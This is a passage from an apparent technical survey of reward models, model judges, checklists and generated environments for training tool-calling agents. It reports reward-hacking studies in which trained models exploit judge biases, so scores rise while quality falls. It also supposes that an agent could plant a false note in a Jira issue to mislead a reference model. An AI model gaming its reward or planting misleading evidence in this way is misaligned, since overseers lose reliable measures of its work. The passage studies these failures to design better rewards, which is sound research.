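| Qwen3-32B | 82.8 → 84.2 | 38.3 → 39.6 |
| xLAM-2-8B | 67.8 → 72.5 | 67.0 → 61.6 |
| xLAM-2-32B | 75.4 → 77.4 | 65.3 → 63.3 |

In each cell, the left figure is for a single answer and the right figure is for the answer ToolRM-14B picked. The single-turn gains carry over to unfamiliar tools, but multi-turn accuracy fell for all four xLAM-2 models with reported multi-turn results. These models are specialised in tool use, and the larger ones were already much better at multi-turn tasks than the Qwen models. Agarwal and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across model families and don't discuss this decline.

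ToolRM also tends to choose a call when the right response is to make none. With Qwen3-1.7B on BFCL's single-turn questions, it cut wrong argument values from 321 to 231, but unnecessary calls rose from 185 to 210. An agent trained on its scores might learn to act on requests it should decline. The study did not test this, because it used ToolRM to select answers and filter fine-tuning data, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

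### Newer reward models for tool calls

*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces another model named ToolRM, which reads two candidate responses, writes a critique and picks the better one. Its 30,000 training pairs come from a rule similar to ToolRL's. The rule gives a score of zero for a wrong number of calls or a duplicate, and otherwise the score depends on the share of matching arguments. The researchers then trained the judge with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 for choosing the response that the rule had scored higher.

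An earlier version of the judge scored one response at a time. It learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data instead of analysing the calls, and it did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The pairwise version avoids this problem but is less convenient as a training reward, because a group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs, which means 56 comparisons if the judge compares each pair in both orders.

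Li and colleagues considered the wrong calls in FC-RewardBench too trivial for strong models, so they built a harder test with multi-turn tasks and mistakes by seven leading models of the time. A judge gets credit only if it makes the right choice whichever order the options appear in. Training raised the score of their best model, with 4 billion parameters, from 57.6% to 71.9%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.2%. The trained model scored only 52.1% on the multi-turn tasks.

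InternLM2-7B-Reward, a general reward model that gives each response a number, scored 71.2% overall and 61.2% on the multi-turn tasks. The comparison favours it, because random scores would be right half the time, while random choices between two responses would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time. A later version of the study, *ToolRM* (2026), reports accuracy gains of up to 17.94% and adds that the model can support reinforcement learning of an agent.

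Other reward models differ in how much of an attempt they score at once. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), the judge is prompted to critique the agent's reasoning and tool use, including any invented arguments, and then give one score between 0 and 1 for the whole attempt. ToolPRM scores each argument as a separate step. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPRM along with several other recent models and benchmarks. Two findings from those benchmarks matter for training. Judges tend to label steps as correct, and they agree less with a programmed reference on harder tasks.

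### Five ways a correct value can arise

Ma and colleagues studied which correct arguments judges reject, which overall accuracy doesn't show. They tested seven judges that look at one argument at a time and estimate the probability that its value is correct. Two of them, CLM and Jev, were built to return this probability. The other five are language models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and their estimate is the probability that their answer begins with "Yes".

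A judge rarely sees everything the agent saw. In this study, the judge received the request, the last few calls and the first 1,000 characters of each response. The study used this limit because deployed agents shorten their context in similar ways. For example, a tool in OpenAI's software for building agents trims older responses longer than 500 characters.

The study sorts values by where they come from. A program checks the categories in the order below and assigns the first that fits.

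| Origin of the value | Example |
|---|---|
| Visible: it appears in the conversation shown to the judge | An airport that the user named |
| History-only: it appears in the full history, but not in the part the judge sees | An id far down a long search result |
| Format: it matches the history after a change of format | "2026-03-05" for "5 March 2026" |
| Default: it is the default in the schema | Image quality "high", which the user didn't mention |
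| No source: none of these rules finds a match | A check-out date worked out from "three nights" |

One of the history-only values is a vehicle id. A user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it at Brisbane Airport. The agent searches for cars and then requests details of vehicle 657356933, which is correct. The search response is 8,560 characters long and the id first appears at character 2,946, so the judges can't see it. All four judges in this example rejected the id.

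### The derivation gap

Judges use very different parts of the probability scale. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B gave 80% of correct arguments a score of at least 0.002, while the corresponding score for CLM was 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold τ for each judge and benchmark, at which the judge accepts exactly 80% of all correct arguments. If A_τ(p) is the share of correct values of origin *p* that the judge accepts at that threshold, the derivation gap is

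Gap_τ(p) = A_τ(visible) − A_τ(p).

For example, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 86.57% of correct visible values on FC-RewardBench but only 50.54% of correct defaults, a gap of 36.03 points.

The study used three benchmarks. It took 630 FC-RewardBench requests in which the wrong call had a wrong value. ComplexFuncBench has multi-step tasks such as travel booking, with long responses and wrong calls made by 30 models. FinTrace has financial queries, and the researchers made its wrong calls by changing one argument, for example by moving a date by a year or more.

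| Judge | FC-RewardBench: defaults | ComplexFuncBench: history-only | ComplexFuncBench: all but visible | FinTrace: all but visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 31.93 | 66.63 | 30.76 | 25.95 |
| Jev | 20.26 | 59.39 | 22.67 | 27.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.26 | 76.81 | 34.71 | 23.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.40 | 74.87 | 33.30 | 24.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.03 | 57.08 | 25.99 | 29.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.00 | 55.97 | 23.95 | 23.31 |
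| Mistral-7B | 50.51 | 80.54 | 36.13 | 30.68 |

When the study pools all values that are not visible, the gap is 22.67 to 36.13 points on ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace. On FC-RewardBench it is at most 12.29 points, but the gap for correct default values there is 14.40 to 50.51 points. Missing text can't explain the gaps for defaults, because the requests have no earlier calls, nothing was cut, and the schema shown to the judge states each default.

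Error rates don't justify judges' distrust of default values, since 77% of defaults were correct, compared with 75% of visible values. History-only values on ComplexFuncBench were also correct about as often as visible ones. On FinTrace, however, only 45% of the values with no source were correct, compared with 97.5% of visible values, so some of the judges' caution there was justified.

Neither using a larger model nor letting the 27B model reason before it answered removed the gap. The gap fell by about 20 points for history-only values from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.8-27B, but rose by about 15 points for defaults. These two models differ in generation as well as size. Ma and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

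### When the visible value is the wrong one

A judge that only lacked information should be uncertain about a correct value. To test this, the researchers rewrote 257 requests from FC-RewardBench. They moved one value from each request into the response to an earlier call, where it was one of eight entries. The new request identified the right entry by an attribute that only this entry had. In one version, the correct entry came second, where the judge could see it. In the other, it came last, beyond the 1,000-character limit, while a wrong entry remained visible at the top.

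When the correct entry was visible, the four judges in this test had AUROCs of 91.89 to 99.88, where 50 is no better than guessing. When it was hidden, their AUROCs fell to between 39.80 and 49.03. When the correct value was compared only with the visible wrong value, they fell to between 26.71 and 39.88, so the judges usually ranked the wrong value higher.

Showing the full history solved this problem for the three judges that could read it, which reached AUROCs of 98.39 to 99.86. On ComplexFuncBench, it also reduced the gap for history-only values by 37.50 to 62.84 points. But it did not help with values that have no source in the history, and two of the three judges ranked those values less accurately.

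Judges also need more than the relevant text to accept a correct default value. In one example, a user asks about a person's internships without naming an organization, so the correct organization argument is the default, "Not specified". All four judges scored it below their thresholds, even with an added line that repeated the default and noted that the request contained no related words. Across 142 such cases, adding this kind of line changed acceptance by at most 6.18 points. Adding a sentence that said the default applied and explained why was much more effective.

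### A second model writes the expected value

Ma and colleagues call their remedy DEREF, for "derived reference". A second model reads the full history and the schema but not the value that the agent proposed. It writes, in at most three sentences, what the value should be and where it comes from, or that the context doesn't determine it. The judge then scores the proposed value as before, with this text added to its shortened input.

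For the rental car, the second model wrote that the id should be 657356933 and that it came from the search results. CLM's score rose from 0.40 to 0.75 and Jev's from 0.41 to 0.68. All four judges now accepted the id.

| Judge | Hidden-source test | ComplexFuncBench, arguments | ComplexFuncBench, whole calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 43.73 → 98.40 | 63.41 → 85.55 | 52.56 → 73.47 |
| Jev | 45.00 → 98.70 | 75.01 → 88.73 | 56.56 → 78.67 |
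| Qwen3-8B | 39.80 → 98.87 | 66.79 → 83.13 | 55.47 → 67.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.03 → 99.59 | 78.92 → 95.09 | 68.78 → 85.98 |

The figures are AUROCs without and with the derived reference. The controlled test has the most impressive figures, but giving a judge the full history worked about as well there as giving it the reference. The reference had a clearer advantage on ComplexFuncBench, where Qwen3.8-27B reached 95.09 with the reference, compared with 90.27 when it read the full history itself and reasoned before answering.

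The last column is the most relevant to a training reward, which usually has to cover a whole call. A call's score there is the lowest of its argument scores and a separate score for the whole call, so one unfairly low score for a correct argument is enough to lower the score of a correct call. Without the reference, three of the four judges were barely better than guessing on ComplexFuncBench.

Giving the judges the reference does not fully close the gaps. Correct history-only values on ComplexFuncBench still had gaps of 26 to 38 points. On FinTrace, the gap for values with no source hardly changed for three of the four judges.

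The quality of the second model matters too. Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC as a judge on ComplexFuncBench fell from 95.09 to 88.56 when Qwen3-8B wrote the references in its place. The second model also endorsed fewer wrong values on ComplexFuncBench when it could not see the proposed value (1.10%, compared with 6.61% when it could).

### A wrong reference misleads the judge

DEREF gives the learned judge a reference for each argument, though a learned judge was supposed to make references unnecessary. A model writes these references, so the human work doesn't grow with the number of tasks, but the judge's accuracy depends on whether those references are correct.

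To measure this dependence, Ma and colleagues took references that named the correct value and replaced that value with a wrong one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. On FC-RewardBench and ComplexFuncBench, acceptance of correct values fell by 15.36 to 57.07 points, and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20.38 to 57.79 points. The wrong references had less effect on FinTrace, where judges already rejected the artificial errors easily.

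In one case, the user asked for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, and the altered reference quoted the request but gave the time as 15:00. All four judges rejected 17:00 and accepted 15:00, although they could have caught the mistake from the request they were shown. This is an extreme case, since the researchers picked it from the few in which all four judges reversed both verdicts.

A reference can also be too narrow. The benchmarks give one correct value per argument, so a judge is scored as correct when it rejects an equally good alternative. Two annotators checked 100 supposedly wrong values each from ComplexFuncBench and FinTrace and found two in each set that could also be correct. The share would probably be higher for free text.

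### Many defaults and long responses

A large API is likely to have many optional arguments with defaults. Suppose two rollouts create identical Jira sub-tasks, but one leaves out the priority while the other fills in its default value. A judge that is biased against filled-in defaults would score the second rollout lower, and GRPO would then train the agent to leave the argument out. This is mostly harmless for a default, but the same bias would penalize correct values that the agent had to work out or look up.

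A program could correct part of this by treating a filled-in default as equivalent to a missing argument. But 23% of the default values in FC-RewardBench were wrong, so the program could not accept every default and would still need a way to tell whether the request calls for a different value.

Long responses create a more serious problem. If a search returns 200 issues and the right one is number 150, a judge whose input has been shortened may score an id from the top of the list higher than the correct one. Training on that score could teach an agent to pick early search results. This is a prediction, because Ma and colleagues measured judgments and didn't train an agent, but it follows directly from the ranking they found in the hidden-source test.

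Judges might avoid this problem by searching the log instead of reading all of it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that use tools, lists log search and table queries as ways to collect evidence. But finding the proposed value in the history doesn't show that it is the right one. When Ma and colleagues showed four judges the passages in which a wrong value occurred, three accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values, and the fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted 2. Searching for a proposed id can expose an invented one, but to catch a real id that is wrong, the judge has to look for the evidence that determines the right choice.

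Errors also accumulate as the number of arguments grows. If a judge accepts each correct argument 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept only 74% of correct calls with six arguments. For a large API with long argument lists, the judge therefore needs a very low error rate per argument, or a better way to combine the scores than taking the lowest.

The amount of computing looks manageable. On FinTrace, the second model needed about 0.23 seconds of processing per reference on one Nvidia B200. At that speed, 2,000 tasks with eight rollouts each, five calls per rollout and six arguments per call would require up to 480,000 references and about 30 hours of processing. Rollouts can share references only until their histories diverge.

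DEREF takes the agent's choice of endpoint as given and derives only the values that endpoint should receive. A reward would still need other checks for the choice of endpoint, the number of writes and whether the agent finished the task.

During training, the agent could also learn to manipulate the reference. The second model doesn't see the proposed value, but it does read the agent's earlier calls and the responses to them. Ma and colleagues warn that a misleading response could produce a wrong reference, and they recommend human review for high-stakes calls. The agent could create such a response by, for example, writing a false note into a Jira issue and then reading it back.

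## Checklists and rubrics scored by a model as the training reward

A judge can answer several narrow questions more easily than one broad one. Some developers therefore split each task into a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a checklist or rubric, and reward the model for the share it meets. The Gaia2 verifier uses such questions only for free text. With a checklist or rubric, the judge also decides whether the model called the right endpoint with the right values. A language model usually writes the criteria, so nobody has to choose a comparison rule for each argument.

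### One verdict or five

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, compare two ways of turning a judge's answers into a reward. In the first, the judge reads the request *x* and the response *y* and gives one verdict *J* on the whole:

R_single = J(x, y), which is 0 or 1.

In the second, it gives a separate verdict on each of *K* criteria, c_1 to c_K, and the reward is the average:

R_checklist = [J(x, y, c_1) + … + J(x, y, c_K)] / K.

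In an invented example, a user asks to book a return flight for Lena Weber from Berlin to Lisbon, leaving on 12 June, with a checked bag, for at most €300. The five criteria are the name, the route, the date, the bag and the price. If the judge makes no mistakes, five possible attempts score as follows.

| Attempt | Criteria met | Single verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: books the right flight with a bag for €280 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
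| B: makes the same booking for 12 July | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C: books the right flight without a bag | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D: books 12 July without a bag | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E: books nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a GRPO group contains only B, C, D and E. The single verdict scores all four as zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The checklist gives them advantages of +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68, so the model learns to make a booking, which is the main benefit of partial credit. But the update discourages only the attempt that spent none of Lena's money. It also encourages booking the wrong month as strongly as forgetting the bag, although Lena can add a bag later and a flight on 12 July is useless to her.

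Dash and colleagues call the excess credit the relaxation gap. It is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the response meets all of them and minus 0 otherwise. For B it is 0.8. One version of their method multiplies the score of every incomplete response by a constant. With a constant of 0.5, B would score 0.4, which is further from A's score. But in a group without A, the constant changes nothing, because GRPO rescales the rewards. Weighting the date more heavily than the bag would help in both cases, but somebody has to decide which criteria matter most.

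### When several noisy answers beat one

Model judges make mistakes, and averaging their verdicts across criteria can cancel some of them. A single verdict can have a variance as high as 0.25. If the errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of a checklist score averaged over K criteria is at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five criteria.

Dash and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as a judge on instructions that a program could check. When it judged whole responses, it accepted 47.7% of the correct ones and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones. It rejected some correct responses because it also considered meaning, which the program ignored. When it judged single criteria, it accepted 87.3% of those that were met and rejected 71.7% of those that were not.

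At these rates, the checklist is much better than a single verdict at recognizing the successful flight booking, A, but worse at rejecting the near miss, B. The ideal reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. For A, the expected squared error is 0.52 with a single verdict and 0.04 with the checklist. For B, it is 0.34 with a single verdict and 0.60 with the checklist, which gives this useless booking an average reward of 0.76.

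The training experiment used the same kind of instruction, such as a length limit or a required keyword. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists before training, and they stayed fixed. A program then measured success on the IFEval benchmark, so the judge did not score the final result. The starting model, Cohere's Command R7B, scored 73.9%.

| Source of the reward | Single verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
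| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6% | 85.0% |

With the larger judge, splitting the task no longer helped. Training on the program's exact rules reached 88.9%, so replacing them with generated criteria and a judge lowered the score by about four points.

Most of that loss came from the criteria. In a shorter run of 200 steps, the exact rules reached 87.2%. A checklist of the true constraints, scored by GPT-OSS-20B, reached 85.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's checklist with the same judge reached 82.4%. Judging errors therefore lowered the score by 1.3 points, and faults in the checklist lowered it by another 3.5. A poor judge can still make a good checklist useless. When the untrained 7B model scored DeepSeek-R1's criteria, training brought no gain.

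### CM2: checklists for more than 5,000 simulated tools

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied checklists to conversations with several rounds of tool use. Its training data contain more than 5,000 tools, compared with PROVE's 343, but none has a working implementation. When the model repeats a call from the original conversation exactly, the software replays the recorded response. For any other call, a language model generates a response in the style of the recorded ones. Nobody has to build the endpoints, but the responses don't share a database, so a later read may not reflect an earlier write.

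The researchers started with 310,000 synthetic conversations and filtered them to 30,000 using format rules and a strict review by GPT-5. They used 8,000 of these for initial fine-tuning and 8,000 harder ones for reinforcement learning. GPT-5 then read each training conversation and wrote a checklist for every turn, at about $0.10 per conversation, or roughly $800 in total. The checklists did not change during training.

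Each criterion has a weight and a condition for passing, and it can depend on an earlier criterion. In a published example, a user's van payment exceeds a $500 target, and the agent passes the criterion if it suggests a cheaper option. The criterion has a weight of 0.2 and is marked as essential, so the conversation ends if the agent fails it. This limits the problem with the flight booking, because an agent that fails an essential criterion can't earn credit in later turns, although it keeps the credit from the current turn.

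The judge is a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. The same model also simulates the tool responses. The evaluation uses τ²-Bench, BFCL and ToolSandbox (a benchmark of tools that keep state), none of which uses the training checklists.

| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL multi-turn | BFCL web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model after initial fine-tuning | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
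| More fine-tuning, on the harder conversations | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same conversations | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The 30B judge itself | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

Reinforcement learning beat further fine-tuning by 8 to 14 points, and the trained model outscored its judge on every benchmark except τ²-Bench. Conversations in τ²-Bench can run to 200 turns, but training conversations stopped at 30. In a separate run, Zhang, Song and colleagues trained a stronger 8B model on 5,000 conversations that used τ²-Bench's airline and retail tools. This raised its average from 32.0 to 41.4, compared with 32.8 after fine-tuning on the same data. The largest gain, from 22.4 to 37.0, was in telecom, whose tools were not in the training data.

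These results are the best evidence so far that training can cover thousands of endpoints without a hand-written reward for any of them. They don't show that the checklists were correct, and the study gives no error rate for the checklists or the judge. GPT-5 derived each checklist from a single recorded conversation and was told to assume that the tool calls in it contained no errors, so a mistake that the filter missed could become a requirement.

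Judge noise affected the training. When the researchers assigned credit to individual steps, the reward rose faster at first but then collapsed. It rose more slowly and was more stable when they assigned credit to the whole conversation. Larger groups of rollouts also helped, and the final run sampled 48 rollouts per task on 64 GPUs for 680 hours.

### Reward Engine: testing the criteria before use

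CM2 used its checklists as GPT-5 wrote them. Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, test criteria first and repair those that fail. Their system, developed at Huawei, handles open-ended work such as reconciling spreadsheets or drafting a report from several files. It builds a reward for each task in five steps:

1. Three models list what a good result requires, first from the task alone and then after reading three initial attempts. Another model merges the lists into pass-or-fail tests and rubrics with three grades.
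2. A builder model connects each criterion to a stored check, which is either code or a judge with instructions on what evidence to find. If a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92%, a check can recompute it from the source rows, find 78%, and report both numbers.
3. The system attacks its own checks with cases that should pass, cases with a planted error, and near misses. Other models label these cases without seeing the checks.
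4. If a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair. It accepts the repair only if this fixes at least one failure, keeps every verdict that already agreed with its label, and leaves no case undecided.
5. The system freezes the reward until the next round of attempts is complete.

The fourth step works like regression testing, and it would have suited the Jira ticket reward that had a type error. However, all the labels come from models, and Feng and colleagues did not measure how accurate the labels are. The rule protects wrong and right labels equally. It also can't reveal a requirement that all three models missed.

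No model has been trained on these rewards. The researchers used them to revise an agent's work and to choose among three candidates: one made from the task alone, one revised after feedback from the checks, and one guided by a separate suggestion. The benchmarks' own graders then scored the result out of 100.

| Candidate delivered | WorkBuddy Bench Office, 50 tasks | Claw-Eval, 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|
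| Random choice | 80.4 | 89.1 |
| Always the revised one | 81.1 | 91.0 |
| Choice guided by the reward | 82.2 | 91.5 |
| Best one in hindsight | 87.5 | 95.1 |

The reward was clearly better than a random choice, but not clearly better than always delivering the revision. Compared with separate runs without the system, it added 2.0 points on Claw-Eval (95% interval 0.9 to 3.2) and 1.2 on WorkBuddy (−1.6 to 4.0). The share of tasks that passed in all three rounds rose from 78.4% to 83.7% on Claw-Eval and from 45.0% to 54.0% on WorkBuddy.

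The system never saw the graders' scores, but the graders were not fully independent because DeepSeek V4 Flash both did the tasks and served as the judge inside Claw-Eval's grader. On WorkBuddy, where fixed rules determine 70% to 95% of each score, the gain over unaided runs is too uncertain to count as established.

Feng and colleagues also compared the reward's ranking with the graders' ranking. The reward did not reverse the graders' order for 82.3% of candidate pairs on WorkBuddy and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. A tie doesn't count as a reversal, so a reward that can't tell two candidates apart still gets credit for that pair. The system may also have seen some of these candidates while it built the reward. Feng and colleagues did not test the reward on unseen attempts, which a model produces throughout training.

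### What scoring costs, and why training judges are weak

Published costs are incomplete. CM2 gives a price for writing its checklists but not for scoring a rollout with them, and *Reward Engine* gives no total. *Autorubric* (2026) gives the most complete figure. It reports a cost of about $12 for Gemini 3 Flash to score 50 training steps, which covered some 320 prompts five times each. That is about 0.75 cents each time a prompt was used, and less per rollout if the model made more than one attempt each time. Experts had written an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt.

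*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists judge prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT-4o-mini, and $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If one call scores all the criteria and uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, scoring one pass through 2,000 tasks with eight rollouts each would cost $12 with GPT-4o-mini and $264 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. CM2 queries its judge after every step, so its cost also grows with the length of the attempt. Developers therefore tend to train against a cheap judge and use a strong one only for occasional checks.

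### Where the judge's score and the independent measure part

Those occasional checks show what happens when training runs too long. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on fixed, model-written rubrics for medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, which was tested on HealthBench using criteria written by physicians. *Soft-SVeRL* covers the extreme case, in which the model being trained also scores itself.

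| Run | Training judge | Independent measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to about 28% while the training judge's score rose to 72% |
| Yang and colleagues, science | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell to about 46% by step 600 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 |
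| Dash and colleagues, self-judging | The model itself | IFEval's rules | Fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 |

Only the last row uses a measure that doesn't involve a model. In the other rows, the stronger judge could be wrong. Yang and colleagues answer that a constant bias in the stronger judge would shift its scores up or down, but could not make them fall while the other judge's scores rose. They concede that the stronger judge's errors might change as the trained model's style changes.

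*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A long checklist offers limited protection against reward hacking because averaging over more criteria reduces the noise but not a bias that affects all of them. Training can exploit that bias at every step.

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked how this happens by examining the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in the medical run and 65% by the end. The most common fault, in about a third of cases, was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. This is a reason to give each argument of an API call its own criterion. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%,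 and the HealthBench score was still rising at the last checkpoint.

The rubric was incomplete, so a better judge did not solve everything. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers covered more points but were longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations, where coverage rose by 5 points and appropriateness fell by 28.

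Yang and colleagues reduce the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. In the science run, this cut the fall from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training, as *Reward Engine* does with its checks.

These experiments concern written answers, and CM2 does not report its benchmark scores at successive training steps, so it is unclear whether its model had begun to decline. Its checklists do share the bias towards things that should be present. GPT-5 was instructed not to limit the number of tool calls, and the example question in its instructions was whether a call with the right value exists. For the Jira request, a checklist written this way would pass an agent that created the sub-task twice. It would also pass one that deleted another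 issue, unless a criterion forbade the deletion.

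## Generated environments with generated checks: Agent World Model

Comparing the database before and after an attempt would expose both the duplicate sub-task and the deleted issue. CM2 can't make this comparison because its simulated tools don't share a database. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write complete environments, each with a database, working tools and a checking program for every task. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. Apart from the prompts, people supplied little more than a list of 100 popular websites.

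### From a website's name to a working service

GPT-5 generates the environments in five steps:

1. It proposes websites and apps and describes what people do there. Filters remove near-duplicates and services that depend on their content, such as news sites and search engines, because a model can invent plausible bookings but not a useful search index. The final list mixes real services, including Jira and Gmail, with invented ones.
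2. It writes ten tasks for each service. Each task is one sentence that contains all the necessary values, and the user is already logged in.
3. It designs a database for the ten tasks and fills it with records, including some that a correct search should not return. The average database has 18.5 tables and 129 records.
4. It specifies the tools and then writes the Python code behind them. The average environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code. In pilot experiments, writing the code without a specification often produced inconsistent tools.
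5. It writes a checking function for each task, using the task and the initial contents of the database. It also describes in words what success and failure would look like.

The pipeline runs the generated code. If it fails, a model summarizes the error message and GPT-5 tries again, up to five times. More than 85% of the databases, sample data and tool programs worked on the first attempt, and the rest needed 1.13 repairs on average.

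These repairs fix only code that crashes. A server passes if it starts, responds and lists its tools, so it would pass even if one of those tools assigned every sub-task to the wrong colleague. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also don't describe testing the checking functions on attempts with known outcomes, as *Reward Engine* does to find faulty checks.

### Why the tasks come before the tools

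In Agent World Model, the generator builds each environment from its tasks, adding a table or an endpoint only if a task needs it. The pipeline therefore needs no API documentation and no search for valid combinations of tools. With an existing API, a developer has to find out which requests the endpoints can satisfy. PROVE, for example, had to find workable chains of tools before a model could write a request. Every task in Agent World Model should also be possible from the start, because the generator creates the records that the task mentions.

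This order avoids the difficulty of a large API rather than solving it. Each generated API is only as large as its ten tasks require, and about 90% have at most 45 tools. The agent works in one environment at a time, so it never chooses among hundreds of endpoints. The total of 35,062 tools across all environments reflects the variety of the training data, not the size of any one service.

### What the generated checks cost

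| Step | Cost per 100 samples |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | $0.43 |
| Tasks | $0.56 |
| Database design | $3.59 |
| Sample data | $13.75 |
| Tool specifications | $23.74 |
| Tool code | $12.81 |
| Checking code | $2.21 |
| **Total** | **$57.09** |

Wang and colleagues don't define a sample, which affects the cost estimate because each environment has ten checking functions. If a sample is one environment, the whole collection cost $571, including $22 for all 10,000 checking functions. If a sample of checking code is the function for one task, the functions cost $221 and the collection about $770. In either case, a checking function costs less than three cents, whereas each Gaia2 task needed the work of four people.

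Judging rollouts with GPT-5 adds about $1.80 to each training step, which covers up to 1,024 rollouts. The longest run, at 96 steps, would therefore cost about $173 to judge.

### The code reports and the judge decides

In one published task, the user asks the agent to find the song "Blinding Lights" and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The checking function looks up the song and the playlist in copies of the database from before and after the attempt. It returns the number of tracks in each copy, a list of new tracks, and a field that is true only if the agent added the song.

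GPT-5 reads this report together with the agent's trace and classifies the outcome. The reward is 1 if the agent completed the task, 0.1 if it completed part of it, and 0 if it made an error or ran into a fault in the environment. GPT-5 is warned that the report may be empty or wrong.

Each source can reveal mistakes that the other misses. The playlist function wouldn't report that the agent had deleted a different playlist, but the trace would show the call. In another published example, a tool error misled the agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it. Those calls succeeded, so a judge that read only the trace could have accepted the attempt, but the database showed that the original event hadn't changed.

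A third example is less convincing. An agent tried to create a routine, a tool malfunctioned, and the database looked the same before and after. The judge accepted the attempt because the trace suggested that the action had succeeded without changing anything. Wang and colleagues say the judge prevented a false rejection. But if the routine already existed, the task was complete before the agent started, and the agent learned little from the reward.

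A separate program checks the format of every call. If the agent invents a tool name or supplies arguments that don't match the schema, the rollout ends immediately with a reward of −1. Without this penalty, the format error rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and the completion rate stayed below 40%. With it, format errors soon became rare and the average rollout took about 27% less time. Schema checks are useful here because they only penalize malformed calls, and a valid call earns nothing unless it helps complete the task.

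The same program can penalize an agent for declining a request, because it requires at least one successful tool call in any multi-turn attempt. Wang and colleagues suggest this explains a weakness on BFCL's hallucination tests, where the 8B model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. The scores of the 4B and 14B models hardly changed.

### Judge alone, code alone, and both together

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 3,315 tasks from 526 of the environments, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per task. They compared the combined reward with two simpler ones. The judge-only reward uses the trace without the database report. The code-only reward compares the databases, checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0.

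None of the three test benchmarks uses the generated environments. MCP-Universe uses real Model Context Protocol servers, such as those for maps and financial data. For τ²-Bench, the table gives the success rate for a single attempt and the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Reward | BFCL | τ²-Bench, one attempt | τ²-Bench, four attempts | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
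| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Combined | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
| 8B | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Combined | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
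| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Combined | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

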